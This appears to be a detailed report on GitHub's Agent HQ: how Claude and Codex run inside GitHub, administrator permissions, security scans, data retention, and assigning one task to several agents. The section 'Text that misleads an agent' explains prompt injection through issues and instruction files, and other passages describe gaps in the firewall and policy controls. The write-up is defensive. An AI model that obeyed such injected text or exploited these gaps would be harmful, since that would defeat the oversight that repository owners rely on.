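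Microsoft's connection to Anthropic was newer and smaller. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, named Anthropic's commitment as one reason that the value of new commercial contracts more than tripled that quarter. Microsoft also resold Claude through Foundry, its service for building AI applications, and counted more than 1,500 customers that had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models there.

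These ties made it less costly for Microsoft to let customers choose Claude or Codex. If a Copilot subscriber moved from Copilot's agent to Codex, Microsoft kept the subscription and also stood to gain from OpenAI's success. But the ties can't fully explain the plan, because GitHub also invited Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, office software and AI models.

### Rising subscriptions and the cost of competitors' models

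Copilot gained about two million paying subscribers in a year, which might seem to contradict the idea that Microsoft acted under pressure. Subscriptions to Pro+, its most expensive individual plan, rose 77% in the last quarter of 2025. The Codex preview for Pro+ subscribers may have contributed, but Microsoft did not break down the increase.

Dylan Patel estimates that Copilot's revenue doubled while the market grew about tenfold, so Copilot was falling behind even as it grew. That was serious enough to worry Microsoft, but the growth rules out the explanation that GitHub turned to its competitors because Copilot's customers were leaving in large numbers.

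The cost of the competing models makes Microsoft's motives harder to explain. GitHub charged a flat amount per session, so a difficult task could cost it more in model use than the customer paid. A company interested mainly in quick profits probably would not have chosen this arrangement.

Computing capacity was scarce, and Hood told investors in January 2026 that Microsoft met the needs of its own products, including GitHub Copilot, before giving the rest to Azure customers. She said Azure would have grown by over 40% instead of 39% if it had received all the AI chips added in the previous two quarters. On the same call, Nadella said a new Copilot customer mattered as much as a new Azure customer because Microsoft considered each customer's long-term value.

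According to Newcomer, GitHub employees were frustrated by mixed messages from Microsoft about whether to expand Copilot's reach or make more money from it. The February terms favoured reach but left Microsoft free to change course. Nadella had told Dwarkesh Patel that how much use a subscription included was a pricing decision. GitHub changed course in June, after heavier use of agents had raised its costs.

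### Which explanation fits the evidence

Fear of competition best explains the transfer of engineers to GitHub. Microsoft would have had less need to strengthen its own agents if it had wanted only to host those of other companies. Parikh's recorded remarks support this explanation, since he named Cursor and Claude Code as the reason for an overhaul.

The invitation to Google and the requirement to buy Copilot in order to use Claude or Codex on GitHub both fit better with a plan to control the layer above the agents. The requirement keeps the customer's account and payments with Microsoft whichever agent does the work. Microsoft would have had little reason to do either if it were only trying to protect Copilot's agent.

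No fact from this period supports GitHub's own explanation over the other two. A company trying to keep its developers, or to control where they assign work, would also have tried to make its service convenient. Competition probably made Microsoft act when it did, and its wish to control the organising layer probably determined what it built. Nadella came close to saying so. When Dylan Patel asked why anyone should expect Microsoft to keep winning after losing so much of the market, Nadella replied that "there's no birthright here", and then named Agent HQ as a reason for his optimism.

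## February 2026: how Claude and Codex work inside GitHub

Before February 2026, a Copilot subscription covered only one outside agent, Codex, and only inside VS Code. The February launch let developers assign an issue to Claude or Codex on GitHub itself and get a pull request back, as they already could with Copilot.

### Who could use the agents, and where

On 4 February, GitHub let Copilot Pro+ and Enterprise customers start both agents from github.com, its phone app and VS Code. TechRadar's *GitHub integrates Claude and Codex AI coding agents directly into GitHub* noted that each session used one premium request, which still limited how much customers could use the agents, and predicted that GitHub would set formal prices later. Both agents were off by default. Individual subscribers had to turn each one on and choose which repositories it could work in, while in companies an administrator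 had to allow them.

When GitHub extended access to Copilot Business and Pro customers on 26 February, it also said that Claude, Codex and Copilot shared one platform. All three could use a repository's code, history, issues, pull requests and written instructions, as well as Copilot Memory, a store of details that Copilot has worked out about the repository. For example, if Copilot had noted that the calendar app's tests need a particular time zone, Claude should be able to use that note too.

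At first, customers on github.com could choose an agent but not the model it ran. GitHub added model selection on 14 April. The Claude agent offered versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, and the Codex agent offered GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

Neither agent can run the other supplier's models. GitHub's *About third-party agents* also lists an "Auto" setting, which lets GitHub choose the model. By June, GitHub had added Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 nano and dropped GPT-5.2-Codex. GitHub still labelled both agents a public preview.

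### One bug fix with Claude

Suppose the calendar team gives Claude the issue about 29 February. GitHub's most detailed instructions are for Copilot's agent, but Claude and Codex are subject to the same security protections and limitations and follow the same route from issue to pull request.

A developer opens the issue, clicks "Assignees" and selects Claude. When assigning an issue to Copilot, the developer can also add instructions or choose a different repository or starting branch. Copilot then receives the issue's title and description, the comments already on it and the added instructions. GitHub warns that Copilot won't see comments added to the issue afterwards, and the same is probably true of Claude. Anyone with more information at that point can comment on the pull request instead.

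GitHub starts a temporary machine, as it does for Copilot, and Claude reads the repository there, corrects the leap-year rule and adds a test. For each task, Claude can work only in the chosen repository and on one branch, and can open only one pull request. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a session must finish within 59 minutes, and customers cannot extend this limit. The leap-year fix fits within these limits, but if the team kept its phone app in a separate repository, fixing the rule there too would take a second task.

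Claude commits its changes to the branch, opens a draft pull request, and asks the developer for a review when it finishes. Claude may already have run the tests on its own machine, but by default the team's automated checks don't run on an agent's code until someone with access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub added this step because the checks can have access to passwords and other secrets, and the agent might have changed the files that control the checks. GitHub tells reviewers to look closely at any change in the .github/workflows folder. A team can turn the approval step off, which saves time but removes the safeguard.

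Suppose a colleague notices that the new rule treats every fourth year as a leap year, including 1900. They ask for a correction in a comment that mentions @claude, and Claude revises the code. When someone mentions Copilot in this way, Copilot starts a new session that draws on its earlier work on the pull request. Copilot ignores comments from people who cannot change the repository.

GitHub advises reviewers to submit their comments together. At launch, this could also save money, since a new session for each comment would probably have used another premium request. The team then approves and merges the fix as usual.

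### What the session log shows

A "View session" button on the pull request opens a log of Claude's work. GitHub had redesigned these logs nine days before the launch. Its *Introducing the Agents tab in your repository* (2026) describes logs that group similar tool calls, show the commands an agent ran and display edits as old and new lines. For the calendar bug, a developer might see Claude search for "leap", open the file with the date rules, change it and run the tests. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* adds that the log for Copilot's agent includes the model's reasoning, and that users can check how long a session took and how many tokens it used.

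The log is useful because a pull request shows the proposed code but not everything the agent tried. A reviewer can check whether the agent ran the tests and whether it considered 1900. Copilot's commits link to the log, so a developer who finds a strange rule months later can look up how it got there. Anyone with access to the repository can open the sessions of Copilot's cloud agent and read the prompts as well as the code.

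Developers can follow these logs live on the website or from the command line. Since April, they have also been able to open them without leaving the issue. GitHub's *View and manage agent sessions from issues and projects* (2026) describes a label at the top of each issue that lists its active and completed sessions, and a side panel that shows their progress.

Developers can give Copilot new instructions in the middle of a session, but GitHub does not offer this for third-party agents such as Claude. A developer who sees Claude making a mistake can either stop it, which keeps any commits it has already pushed, or wait for it to finish and comment on the pull request. If the developer waits on a long task, Claude could spend most of an hour on the wrong approach.

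### Other ways to start a session

Developers can start a task without an issue. In a repository's Agents tab, they type a request, click the Copilot icon in the text box and choose Claude or Codex. This suits small jobs that nobody has written up as issues. Developers can also tell the agent not to open a pull request.

Both agents can work on existing pull requests. For example, a developer might correct the leap-year rule by hand, then mention @codex in a comment to ask for tests covering 1900 and 2000. The developer can also assign the pull request to Codex. Developers can start and follow sessions from the "Agents" view in GitHub Mobile.

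To use the agents in VS Code, developers needed version 1.109, which Microsoft released on the day of the launch. They had to choose a session type as well as an agent. Support for Copilot's command-line tool was to come later.

### Local, background and cloud sessions

The session types differ in where the agent works and how closely the developer follows it. VS Code's *Your Home for Multi-Agent Development* (2026) recommends local sessions for work that the developer wants to steer. In these sessions, the agent runs on the developer's computer and edits the open project directly, which helps when the cause of a bug is still unclear.

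A background session also runs on the developer's computer, but without supervision. It uses a Git worktree, a second working copy of the repository, so the agent's edits stay separate from the developer's. At launch, this meant giving the task to Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, according to VS Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026).

A cloud session runs on GitHub's machines, and colleagues can follow it through the issue or pull request. Claude worked on the 29 February bug in a cloud session.

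| Session type | Where the agent works | Agents in February 2026 | Agents in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The open project on the developer's computer | Copilot, Claude and Codex | Copilot, Claude and Codex |
| Background | A separate copy on the developer's computer | Copilot only | Copilot, Claude and Codex, but no longer as a separate type |
| Cloud | GitHub's machines | Copilot, Claude and Codex | All three from github.com; VS Code's guide describes only Copilot |

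Local Codex sessions still required OpenAI's extension and a Copilot Pro+ subscription. A Pro customer could therefore assign an issue to Codex on github.com from 26 February but could not run Codex locally with the same subscription. The local Claude agent was new in version 1.109. It came with the editor as a preview and used the Claude models in the customer's Copilot plan, according to GitHub (2026).

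Developers could also move a session from one place to another. VS Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) suggests planning a task locally and then handing it to an agent in the cloud. For the calendar app, the developer could work out how the leap-year rule should work with a local agent, then leave the coding and testing to a cloud agent.

By December, VS Code had reorganised these choices. Developers now pick a harness first and then, where the harness allows it, choose whether the agent works in the project folder or a separate worktree. "Local" now refers to an older Microsoft harness, which is due for removal by February 2027. The Copilot, Claude and Codex harnesses can also run on the developer's machine. Handing over work has also become more limited. Claude and Codex can take over a session from the old Local harness but can't pass their own sessions to another harness or to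 the cloud.

It is less clear whether developers can still start Claude or Codex in the cloud from VS Code. The December guide says the editor's cloud option runs the Copilot harness. But a mid-2026 VS Code tutorial explains how to choose Claude or Codex for a cloud session, and GitHub's June documentation lists the editor as a place to start them. Either way, developers can start the session on github.com.

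### What the suppliers provide and what GitHub provides

Anthropic and OpenAI provide the models and the harnesses. GitHub runs Claude through the Claude Agent SDK. According to GitHub's *OpenAI Codex*, the Codex agents on GitHub and in VS Code are both based on a similar kit, the Codex SDK.

Microsoft's editor team writes that its Claude agent has the same prompts, tools and overall design as other agents built with Anthropic's kit. The Claude agent on github.com also uses that kit, so it probably works similarly. When Claude looks for the leap-year rule, the kit determines which search and editing tools it can use, while GitHub controls the machine they run on and how long they can run.

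GitHub also gives each agent an identity. When a customer enables Claude, GitHub installs a GitHub App, which lets software act on the site without using a person's account. The app for Claude is called "anthropic code agent" and the one for Codex "openai code agent". The audit log records the apps' actions, but the account's list of installed apps doesn't include either app. An administrator who checks only that list could wrongly conclude that neither agent has access.

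GitHub also handles the billing and review, as it had planned in October. The disadvantage is that a failure can come from either company's part of the system. If Claude can't run the calendar tests, its harness may have used the wrong command, or GitHub's machine may lack a program the tests need. The developer may have to read the log to learn which company to ask for help.

### Using Claude Code or Codex directly

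A developer can also use Claude Code or Codex directly, without going through Agent HQ. Anthropic or OpenAI provides the harness either way, so the code will probably be of similar quality if the model is the same. The two options differ more in convenience and control.

GitHub's version needs no setup on the developer's computer, and it keeps the issue, the log and the review together. GitHub exaggerates the difference when it contrasts this with agents that start from "stateless prompts" with no information about the project. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex also loads the repository and lets the user open a pull request, and Claude's harness has a command that fetches a pull request's comments. The larger benefit is that colleagues can find an agent's work without asking whoever started it.

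In exchange, the developer accepts GitHub's limits on time, repositories and models. The agents can't work on code hosted on another site. The developer also gives up some control during the work. In a local Claude session in VS Code, the developer can let Claude edit freely, or have it ask before making changes or present a plan first. A cloud session runs unattended, so the main chance to correct the agent comes after it has finished.

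Using an agent directly also gives a team more ways to build it into other software. OpenAI documents a GitHub Action that starts Codex in response to events on GitHub, and a way for other agents to call Codex as a tool. With the GitHub Action, a team could have Codex examine every new bug report without anyone assigning the reports to it.

Developers can combine the two approaches in VS Code. By December, a developer using Claude there could switch, from one request to the next, between models paid for through Copilot and models paid for through their own Anthropic account. Codex could run on a ChatGPT account, even a free one, through an experimental feature, but using it through Copilot still required Pro+. According to VS Code, when developers use a supplier's account, that supplier's usage limits and data rules apply. This could matter to a company that has approved Microsoft's terms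 but not Anthropic's.

GitHub's version is easier for a short, well-described issue such as the leap-year bug, especially for a team that already reviews its code there. Using Claude or Codex directly makes more sense for long tasks, or when the developer expects to change the instructions along the way.

### Problems that early users reported

Early users described several problems in discussion 186179 on GitHub's community forum. These anecdotes can't show how common the problems were, because people who run into trouble are more likely to post.

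Some users had trouble finding Claude and Codex, possibly because of GitHub's access rules. Pro and Business customers had no access for the first three weeks, and even customers on the right plan had to turn the agents on. In a large company, administrators had to allow them for the whole enterprise and then for the organisation within it. Anyone using the agents in VS Code also needed version 1.109 or later.

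Users also reported differences in machine images, the templates that determine which software a temporary machine starts with. If Copilot's machine included a program that the calendar tests needed and Claude's did not, Claude might have to install it or leave the tests unrun. A team comparing the two agents could then wrongly attribute the difference in results to the agents themselves.

Other comments were about how well the agents followed AGENTS.md, a project's file of standing instructions. Copilot's own agent reads this file and Claude's equivalent, CLAUDE.md, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*. GitHub says Claude and Codex can also use repository instructions, but an agent can read an instruction and still not follow it. OpenAI documents AGENTS.md for Codex, while Claude's own commands create and edit CLAUDE.md, so a team that uses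 both agents could reasonably keep the same rules in both files.

A team needs something stricter than a text file for rules that an agent must not break. If the calendar team wants every date change tested against 1900, it can add that test to its automated checks and refuse to merge code that fails. VS Code similarly distinguishes instructions, which only guide an agent, from hooks, which run a team's own commands at fixed points in a session regardless of what the model does.

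## What administrators can permit and how agents' code is checked

Claude and Codex can't work in a company's repositories until administrators turn them on. GitHub then limits what the agents can access and scans the code they write. These controls are useful, but they have more gaps than you would expect from GitHub's general statements about security.

### Who can turn an agent on

A large company has one GitHub account for the whole business, called an enterprise. The enterprise contains one or more organisations, which own the repositories. An agent needs permission at each level.

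| Level | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Enterprise owners and the AI managers they appoint | Whether organisations may use Claude, Codex or both |
| Organisation | Organisation owners | Whether to turn on each agent that the enterprise permits |
| Repository | Organisation owners | Where cloud agents can work; Claude and Codex get the same repositories as Copilot |
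| Individual plan | The subscriber | Which agents to turn on, and in which repositories |

Suppose the calendar app belongs to a company with two organisations, one for consumer apps and one for payroll software. The enterprise owner permits Claude. The owner of the apps organisation turns it on and opens the calendar repository to cloud agents, so a developer can assign the 29 February issue to Claude. The payroll owner leaves Claude off, so developers there can't use it on GitHub even though they have the same Copilot plan. If the enterprise owner later withdraws permission, the calendar team loses Claude too, because GitHub doesn't let an organisation override the enterprise's choice.

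Each agent has its own switch, so Codex and Copilot would keep working if an administrator turned off Claude. GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* warns that turning off Copilot's cloud agent does not turn off the third-party agents. An administrator who wanted to stop all agents after an incident would have to turn off each one.

Most of these policies apply only to people who get their Copilot licence from the company, so a contractor with a personal plan may fall outside them. GitHub offers a separate switch that blocks Copilot's cloud agent in all of a company's repositories, whoever pays for the licence. The switch may also block Claude and Codex, because they use the same repositories as Copilot. But it is named only for Copilot, so a company that relies on it should test it.

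A developer can have licences through more than one organisation. If those organisations belong to the same enterprise and set a policy differently, the less restrictive setting usually applies, according to GitHub. A strict setting in the payroll organisation might therefore not hold for someone who also has a licence through the apps organisation. If the licences come from different enterprises, the most restrictive setting almost always applies.

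### Agent identities and the audit log

Claude and Codex each act through their own GitHub App, so a company can distinguish their actions from each other's and from those of its staff. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, an audit log entry from an agent session contains a mark showing that an agent acted, the name of the person behind the action, and the session's number. For the 29 February fix, an administrator could use that number to find everything Claude did during the session. The log covers the last 180 days.

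GitHub doesn't explain why it leaves the two apps out of the ordinary list of installed apps. It installs them when someone turns on a partner agent, so it probably expects administrators to manage them with that same setting. A second control in the list could conflict with that setting.

GitHub tells administrators to find agents' actions in the audit log by filtering for the actor "Copilot", but this filter may miss Claude and Codex because their apps have different names. Searching for the marker that identifies any agent is safer.

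The audit log records that Claude started a session, pushed commits and opened a pull request, but not the commands it ran or its reasoning. Those are in the session transcript, which GitHub lets people read on its site but not export. A company that wants to keep the audit log for longer than 180 days can stream it to its own monitoring system. GitHub's guides give different limits for how far back administrators can see a list of sessions, with 24 hours in one and 28 days in another.

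### Limits on branches, secrets and internet access

GitHub says an agent can't change the default branch or merge a pull request. If Claude deleted half of the calendar app's tests by mistake, the damage would stay on its branch until a person merged it. The limit doesn't prevent errors within the branch, so Claude can still propose a wrong leap-year rule.

Teams can add stricter rules, which apply to both agents and developers. For example, the calendar team could require its security staff to approve any change to the login code. Some existing rules block agents entirely. If a repository accepts commits only from certain authors, Copilot's agent cannot work there unless an administrator exempts it.

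Agents also don't receive the passwords and keys that a team stores for its ordinary GitHub Actions jobs, only those it stores for agents. Claude therefore couldn't use the key that publishes the calendar app to an app store unless the team had given it that key. This doesn't protect a password left in the code, because the agent can read the whole repository.

A firewall limits the agent's internet access. By default, it allows connections to GitHub and to common sources of software packages, so Claude could download a date library. If an agent tried to send the calendar app's code to an unknown server, the firewall should block the request. GitHub would then add a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that made the request.

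The firewall covers only commands that the agent runs, not outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol or the steps that prepare the machine before the agent starts. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and that it is not a complete security solution. By default, each repository's administrators can turn the firewall off or add permitted addresses, but an organisation can prevent this. GitHub's firewall guide discusses only Copilot's products, but GitHub says more broadly that third-party agents, which include Claude and Codex, have the same protections.

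### Human review before merging

Human review can catch the widest range of errors. Suppose the user who reported the 29 February bug wanted to enter a yearly birthday. Claude might fix the date rule but leave the app unable to repeat the event in non-leap years. The code would be secure and might pass every test, but a colleague who read the original issue could see that the fix didn't solve the user's problem.

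GitHub's built-in protections don't guarantee that a second person reviews an agent's code. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* lists the ban on approving one's own agent's work among these protections, but the ban has an effect only if the repository requires an approval. Otherwise, the developer who assigned the task could merge Claude's fix without anyone else having read it. GitHub's guidance for enterprises calls the built-in protections "not sufficient on their own" and recommends rules that require an independent review.

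Reviewers can be careless even when a review is required. GitHub reports that agents are already among the top contributors by number of pull requests in many organisations, which gives reviewers more to read. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents warns that people may accept wrong output because the mistakes are hard to notice. As another safeguard, Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* suggests requiring a separate approval before code goes live.

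### What the automatic scans can find

GitHub now runs the same three security scans on code that Claude and Codex write in the cloud as on Copilot's. If Claude added a search box to the calendar app and passed users' input straight to the database, CodeQL could flag the risk of an attack. It would be much less likely to detect that the app showed private appointments to the whole office, because the code might be technically sound but give people access they shouldn't have.

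Secret scanning could find a mapping service key that Claude had copied into a test. It probably wouldn't flag a real customer's name and birthday if Claude used them as test data, although that might be a serious breach of privacy.

The third scan checks newly added packages against GitHub's database of known problems. GitHub says the scan looks for reported malware and for vulnerabilities rated high or critical. If Claude chose a date library with a known critical flaw, the scan should find it. It can't find a flaw that nobody has reported, and it may not flag a less serious one.

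The agent may fail to fix what a scan finds, so the reviewer still has to check. The scans are on by default and follow the repository's Copilot settings, so a team that has turned one off for Copilot has also turned it off for Claude and Codex.

In June 2026 GitHub said that the scans had prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities in Copilot's code since October 2025. This is some evidence that the scans work. But GitHub didn't say how many pull requests it had scanned or estimate how many flaws the scans had missed, so the figure doesn't show how thorough they are.

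These scans did not cover Claude and Codex during their first four months on GitHub, despite Mario Rodriguez's promise of equal restrictions. During that time, GitHub was telling customers that third-party agents had the same security protections as Copilot. Teams could scan Claude's pull requests with their own tools, but a customer who relied on GitHub's statement could have assumed this was unnecessary.

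After June, GitHub ran the same security scans on code from Claude and Codex as on code from its own agent, but it didn't extend Copilot's quality review to those two agents. A team can make Copilot review every pull request, including those from Claude and Codex, but the review can miss errors or report ones that don't exist.

### Text that misleads an agent

An agent's instructions are text, like the issues, comments and project files it reads, so the model can't always distinguish a genuine instruction from a sentence that looks like one. Deliberately exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection.

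It can also happen by accident. Suppose the calendar repository contains an old design note with the incorrect claim that every fourth year is a leap year. Claude might trust the note and write a rule that accepts 29 February 1900, even though 1900 was not a leap year.

Deliberate attempts to mislead an agent are a greater concern in public repositories, where strangers can usually open issues. Copilot's agent responds only to people who can change the repository, and GitHub removes hidden characters that could conceal instructions from human readers. Neither measure addresses visible misleading text. If a developer assigns a stranger's issue to an agent, the agent reads the issue's description as part of the task.

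The developer should therefore read the whole issue before assigning it. GitHub also recommends requiring human review of changes to AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and similar files, because one altered instruction can affect many later sessions. The limits on branches, secrets and internet access reduce the harm a misled agent can do but don't prevent it from being misled.

### Where the controls stop

A company can forbid Claude on GitHub and still have developers using it on the same code, because the cloud policies don't cover agents that run locally in VS Code. *Agent management for enterprises* describes these agents as "not managed through GitHub at all". A developer in the payroll organisation could open a repository in the editor and start Claude there. GitHub's scans of third-party agents' work wouldn't cover that session, because they apply to agents working on GitHub.

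Administrators can now also control the editor through a separate settings file. In June, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced that companies could stop VS Code and Copilot CLI from automatically skipping requests for permission. Two weeks later, GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) explained how to apply the file to both tools. When these managed settings apply, VS Code disables its Claude and Codex harnesses unless an administrator explicitly permits them. A company can therefore close much of this gap through managed settings, but not by blocking Claude on GitHub.

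Administrators can use content exclusions to list files that Copilot should ignore, such as one containing a secret pricing formula. Copilot's cloud agent does not follow the list, and GitHub states that it can see and change the files. Claude and Codex probably can too, since GitHub says they have the same limitations. The desktop Copilot app and Copilot CLI do follow the list, as GitHub announced in September (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026).

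An administrator could easily but mistakenly assume that content exclusions apply to the cloud agent. A note in GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* about products that don't support exclusions names Copilot CLI but not the cloud agent. Policy names can also mislead. GitHub points out that turning off "Copilot can search the web" doesn't cut off the cloud agent's internet access. The administrator has to use the firewall settings for that.

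### Where the models run and what suppliers keep

When Claude works on the calendar app, the code it reads is sent to a computer that runs the model. GitHub says that Anthropic's models in Copilot are hosted by Amazon, Google and Anthropic itself, while OpenAI's are hosted by OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. A customer that chooses Claude may therefore be sending code to companies other than Microsoft, even though Microsoft bills the customer.

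GitHub has zero data retention agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are meant to prevent the suppliers from keeping prompts and answers after processing them. The agreement with Anthropic excludes some of Anthropic's own test features. Amazon also says it doesn't store prompts or answers. GitHub itself still keeps session logs so that developers can read them later.

Some companies also need their data to stay in a particular region. In April 2026 GitHub offered to keep Copilot processing within the United States or the European Union (*Copilot data residency in US + EU and FedRAMP compliance now available*, 2026). The offer covers Copilot features that GitHub considers finished, including its own cloud agent. The Claude and Codex agents are still in public preview and are not listed among the covered features. A European company could therefore use a Claude model in Copilot's agent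 under these terms, but the terms may not cover the Claude agent.

Anthropic's Fable models are an exception to zero retention. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic required prompts to be kept for 30 days, or up to two years if its systems flagged them (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*). Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model, including in GitHub Copilot, but left other Claude models available (Kanchwala, 2026, *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*).

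The same kind of condition applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which GitHub (2026) added to Copilot on 9 November. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs so that its safety systems can look for harmful use. It does not train its models on them. The condition applies whichever harness a customer uses. GitHub's announcement lists Copilot's own agent, but not the Claude agent, among the places where customers can select Fable 5.2.

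On the Business and Enterprise plans, Fable 5.2 is off until an administrator enables it, and enabling it counts as acknowledging the retention requirement. Individual Pro+ subscribers have no administrator to make that decision. Some large customers can use the Fable models without retention until the end of 2026, though an administrator must still turn the model on. From 2027, these customers will need Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated safety monitoring with more choice over storage, including the option to hold their own encryption keys.

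## Giving one task to several agents

GitHub's controls limit the harm a bad change can do, but they don't ensure that an agent's fix is correct. In its launch post, GitHub suggested assigning the same task to Copilot, Claude and Codex and comparing their solutions. This makes it more likely that at least one solution works, but someone still has to identify it, and all three agents may make the same mistake.

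### One issue, three pull requests

Suppose a developer assigns the 29 February issue to all three agents at once. GitHub starts a separate session for each, and within an hour the team has three branches and three draft pull requests. Each pull request is a complete attempt to fix the bug, because the agents don't divide the work.

Copilot changes one line and adds a test for 29 February 2028, but its rule treats every fourth year as a leap year, including 1900. Claude writes the correct rule and adds tests for 1900 and 2000. Codex replaces the team's rule with a standard date library, which also handles every year correctly but requires changes to six files.

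The reviewer first lets the automated checks run on each branch. All three pass, which proves little, because each agent wrote its own new tests. The reviewer then copies Claude's tests for 1900 and 2000 to the other two branches and runs them there, and Copilot's version fails. Choosing between Claude and Codex is a matter of judgement, because Claude's change is easier to check but the library might prevent the next date bug. The session logs may help, for example if they record why Codex changed so many files.

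The reviewer picks Claude's version, marks the draft as ready, and merges it once a colleague has approved it. They close the other two pull requests and delete the branches. If Codex had written a useful extra test, the reviewer could have asked Claude to add it before the merge. Merging both Claude's and Codex's pull requests would be a mistake because they change the same rule in incompatible ways.

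*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 40.2% of 2,807 repositories with agent-written pull requests had at least two open at the same time, though not necessarily for the same task. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that only 8.3% of the repositories received pull requests from more than one of the five agents covered.

### Asking each agent a different question

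The launch post also recommends using several agents for different kinds of review. One checks the architecture, for instance whether parts of the program depend on each other too much. Another looks for edge cases, and a third proposes the smallest change that still works with existing code.

In the calendar app, the agent checking the architecture might find that the reminder service has its own copy of the faulty rule. The agent looking for edge cases might try 1900, 2100 and a birthday that repeats every year. The agent asked for the smallest change might suggest correcting a single line. The team can use all three answers, but if each agent had written a complete fix, the team would merge only one. The probability calculation below applies only to complete fixes.

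### How much three attempts can help

Suppose three agents each succeed independently with probability p. All three fail with probability (1 − p)³, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. If p is 60%, the chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, and the chance of at least one working fix is 93.6%.

| Chance that one agent succeeds | At least one of two | At least one of three |
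|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 65.7% |
| 60% | 84% | 93.6% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

If each agent has a 60% chance of fixing a bug, adding a second raises the chance that at least one fixes it by 24 percentage points, and a third adds less than 10. At 90%, the third agent adds less than one point, so assigning all three makes little sense for easy bugs.

The gain is smaller when agents fail for the same reason. Suppose one issue in five is so badly written that every agent misunderstands it, and each agent independently solves 75% of the rest. Each agent then solves 60% of all issues. But the chance that at least one of the three solves a given issue is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25³), or about 79%, instead of the 93.6% it would be if all their failures were independent. If the agents always failed on the same issues, the chance would be 60%, the same as with one agent.

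Much of the possible benefit also depends on how well the reviewer and the tests identify a working fix. If the team picks one of the three results at random, its chance of merging a working fix goes back to 60%. If the agents' failures are independent, a reviewer who picks a working fix four times out of five when there is one would succeed about 75% of the time.

Reviewing takes time too. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, comparing three changes could take an hour, though perhaps less once the reviewer understands the bug. The reviewer could instead read the changes one at a time and stop at the first that works. If p is 60% and failures are independent, this takes an average of 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 reviews, or about 31 minutes.

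A team could get the same success rate by starting each agent only after the previous one fails. This would use fewer sessions and cost less, but the team would have to wait for another session after each failure. The main advantage of starting all three together is therefore speed. A full comparison is worth the extra half hour mostly when it matters which working fix the team merges, as it might between Claude's rule and Codex's date library.

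### How often different models make the same mistakes

Engineers tried a similar idea long before language models by having separate teams write the same program and combining the results. An experiment by Knight and Leveson found that the teams' programs often failed on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written by language models have this problem too. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, and discarded those that failed a few basic tests.

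Different models often failed the same tests. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs written for a problem shared significantly more failures than chance would predict. The overlap was greater for edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. The calendar team therefore has less reason to expect one agent to catch an unusual case, such as the year 1900, when another misses it.

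Nogueira and colleagues also combined programs by majority vote. With three programs, reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.90, only 43% of the gain they would have expected if the programs failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, the gain was 27% of what they would have expected. Changing the prompt made little difference.

These percentages can't be used directly in the formula above, because a majority vote needs two correct programs and a reviewer needs only one. Many of the models were also small or old by late 2026. But the results give good reason to doubt the 93.6% and to check which models the agents are running. If Copilot's agent is using a Claude model, assigning the issue to Copilot, Claude and Codex may involve only two different models. Liu and Han found that switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as a rerun did, which also suggests that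 the choice of harness would add little variety.

Models still have different strengths. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) tested ten models from five families on three sets of programming tasks and found that even the smaller models solved some problems that the large ones didn't. It also warned that a poor method of choosing among the results can waste this advantage.

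### Comparing agents by their merge rates

A team that wants only one agent might look for the one whose pull requests developers accept most often. The main source for such comparisons is the AIDev dataset. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) described the original version, which contained 456,535 agent-written pull requests, about 90% of them from Codex. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) expanded it to 932,791 pull requests from five agents, with data up to 1 August 2025. Many researchers use a smaller set of 33,596, from repositories with more than 100 stars, because it includes reviews and comments.

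All of this work predates Agent HQ. Developers used Claude Code and Codex directly, with models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced, so the data can't show how well either agent works inside GitHub.

Two studies based on AIDev rank the agents differently. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) calculated acceptance rates for each type of task in the smaller set. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) collected 9,428 agent-written pull requests from 489 popular Python repositories, with data up to November 2025. It estimated each agent's chance of a merge after accounting for differences between repositories and how long each had used agents.

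| Agent | Average acceptance across task types (Rahman and colleagues) | Acceptance of bug fixes (Rahman and colleagues) | Python pull requests merged (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) | Merge probability after adjustment (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 82% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 66% | 57% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Cursor | 67% | 68% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 45% | 42% | 69.4% | 59.6% |
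| Devin | 55% | 43% | 37.8% | 43.0% |

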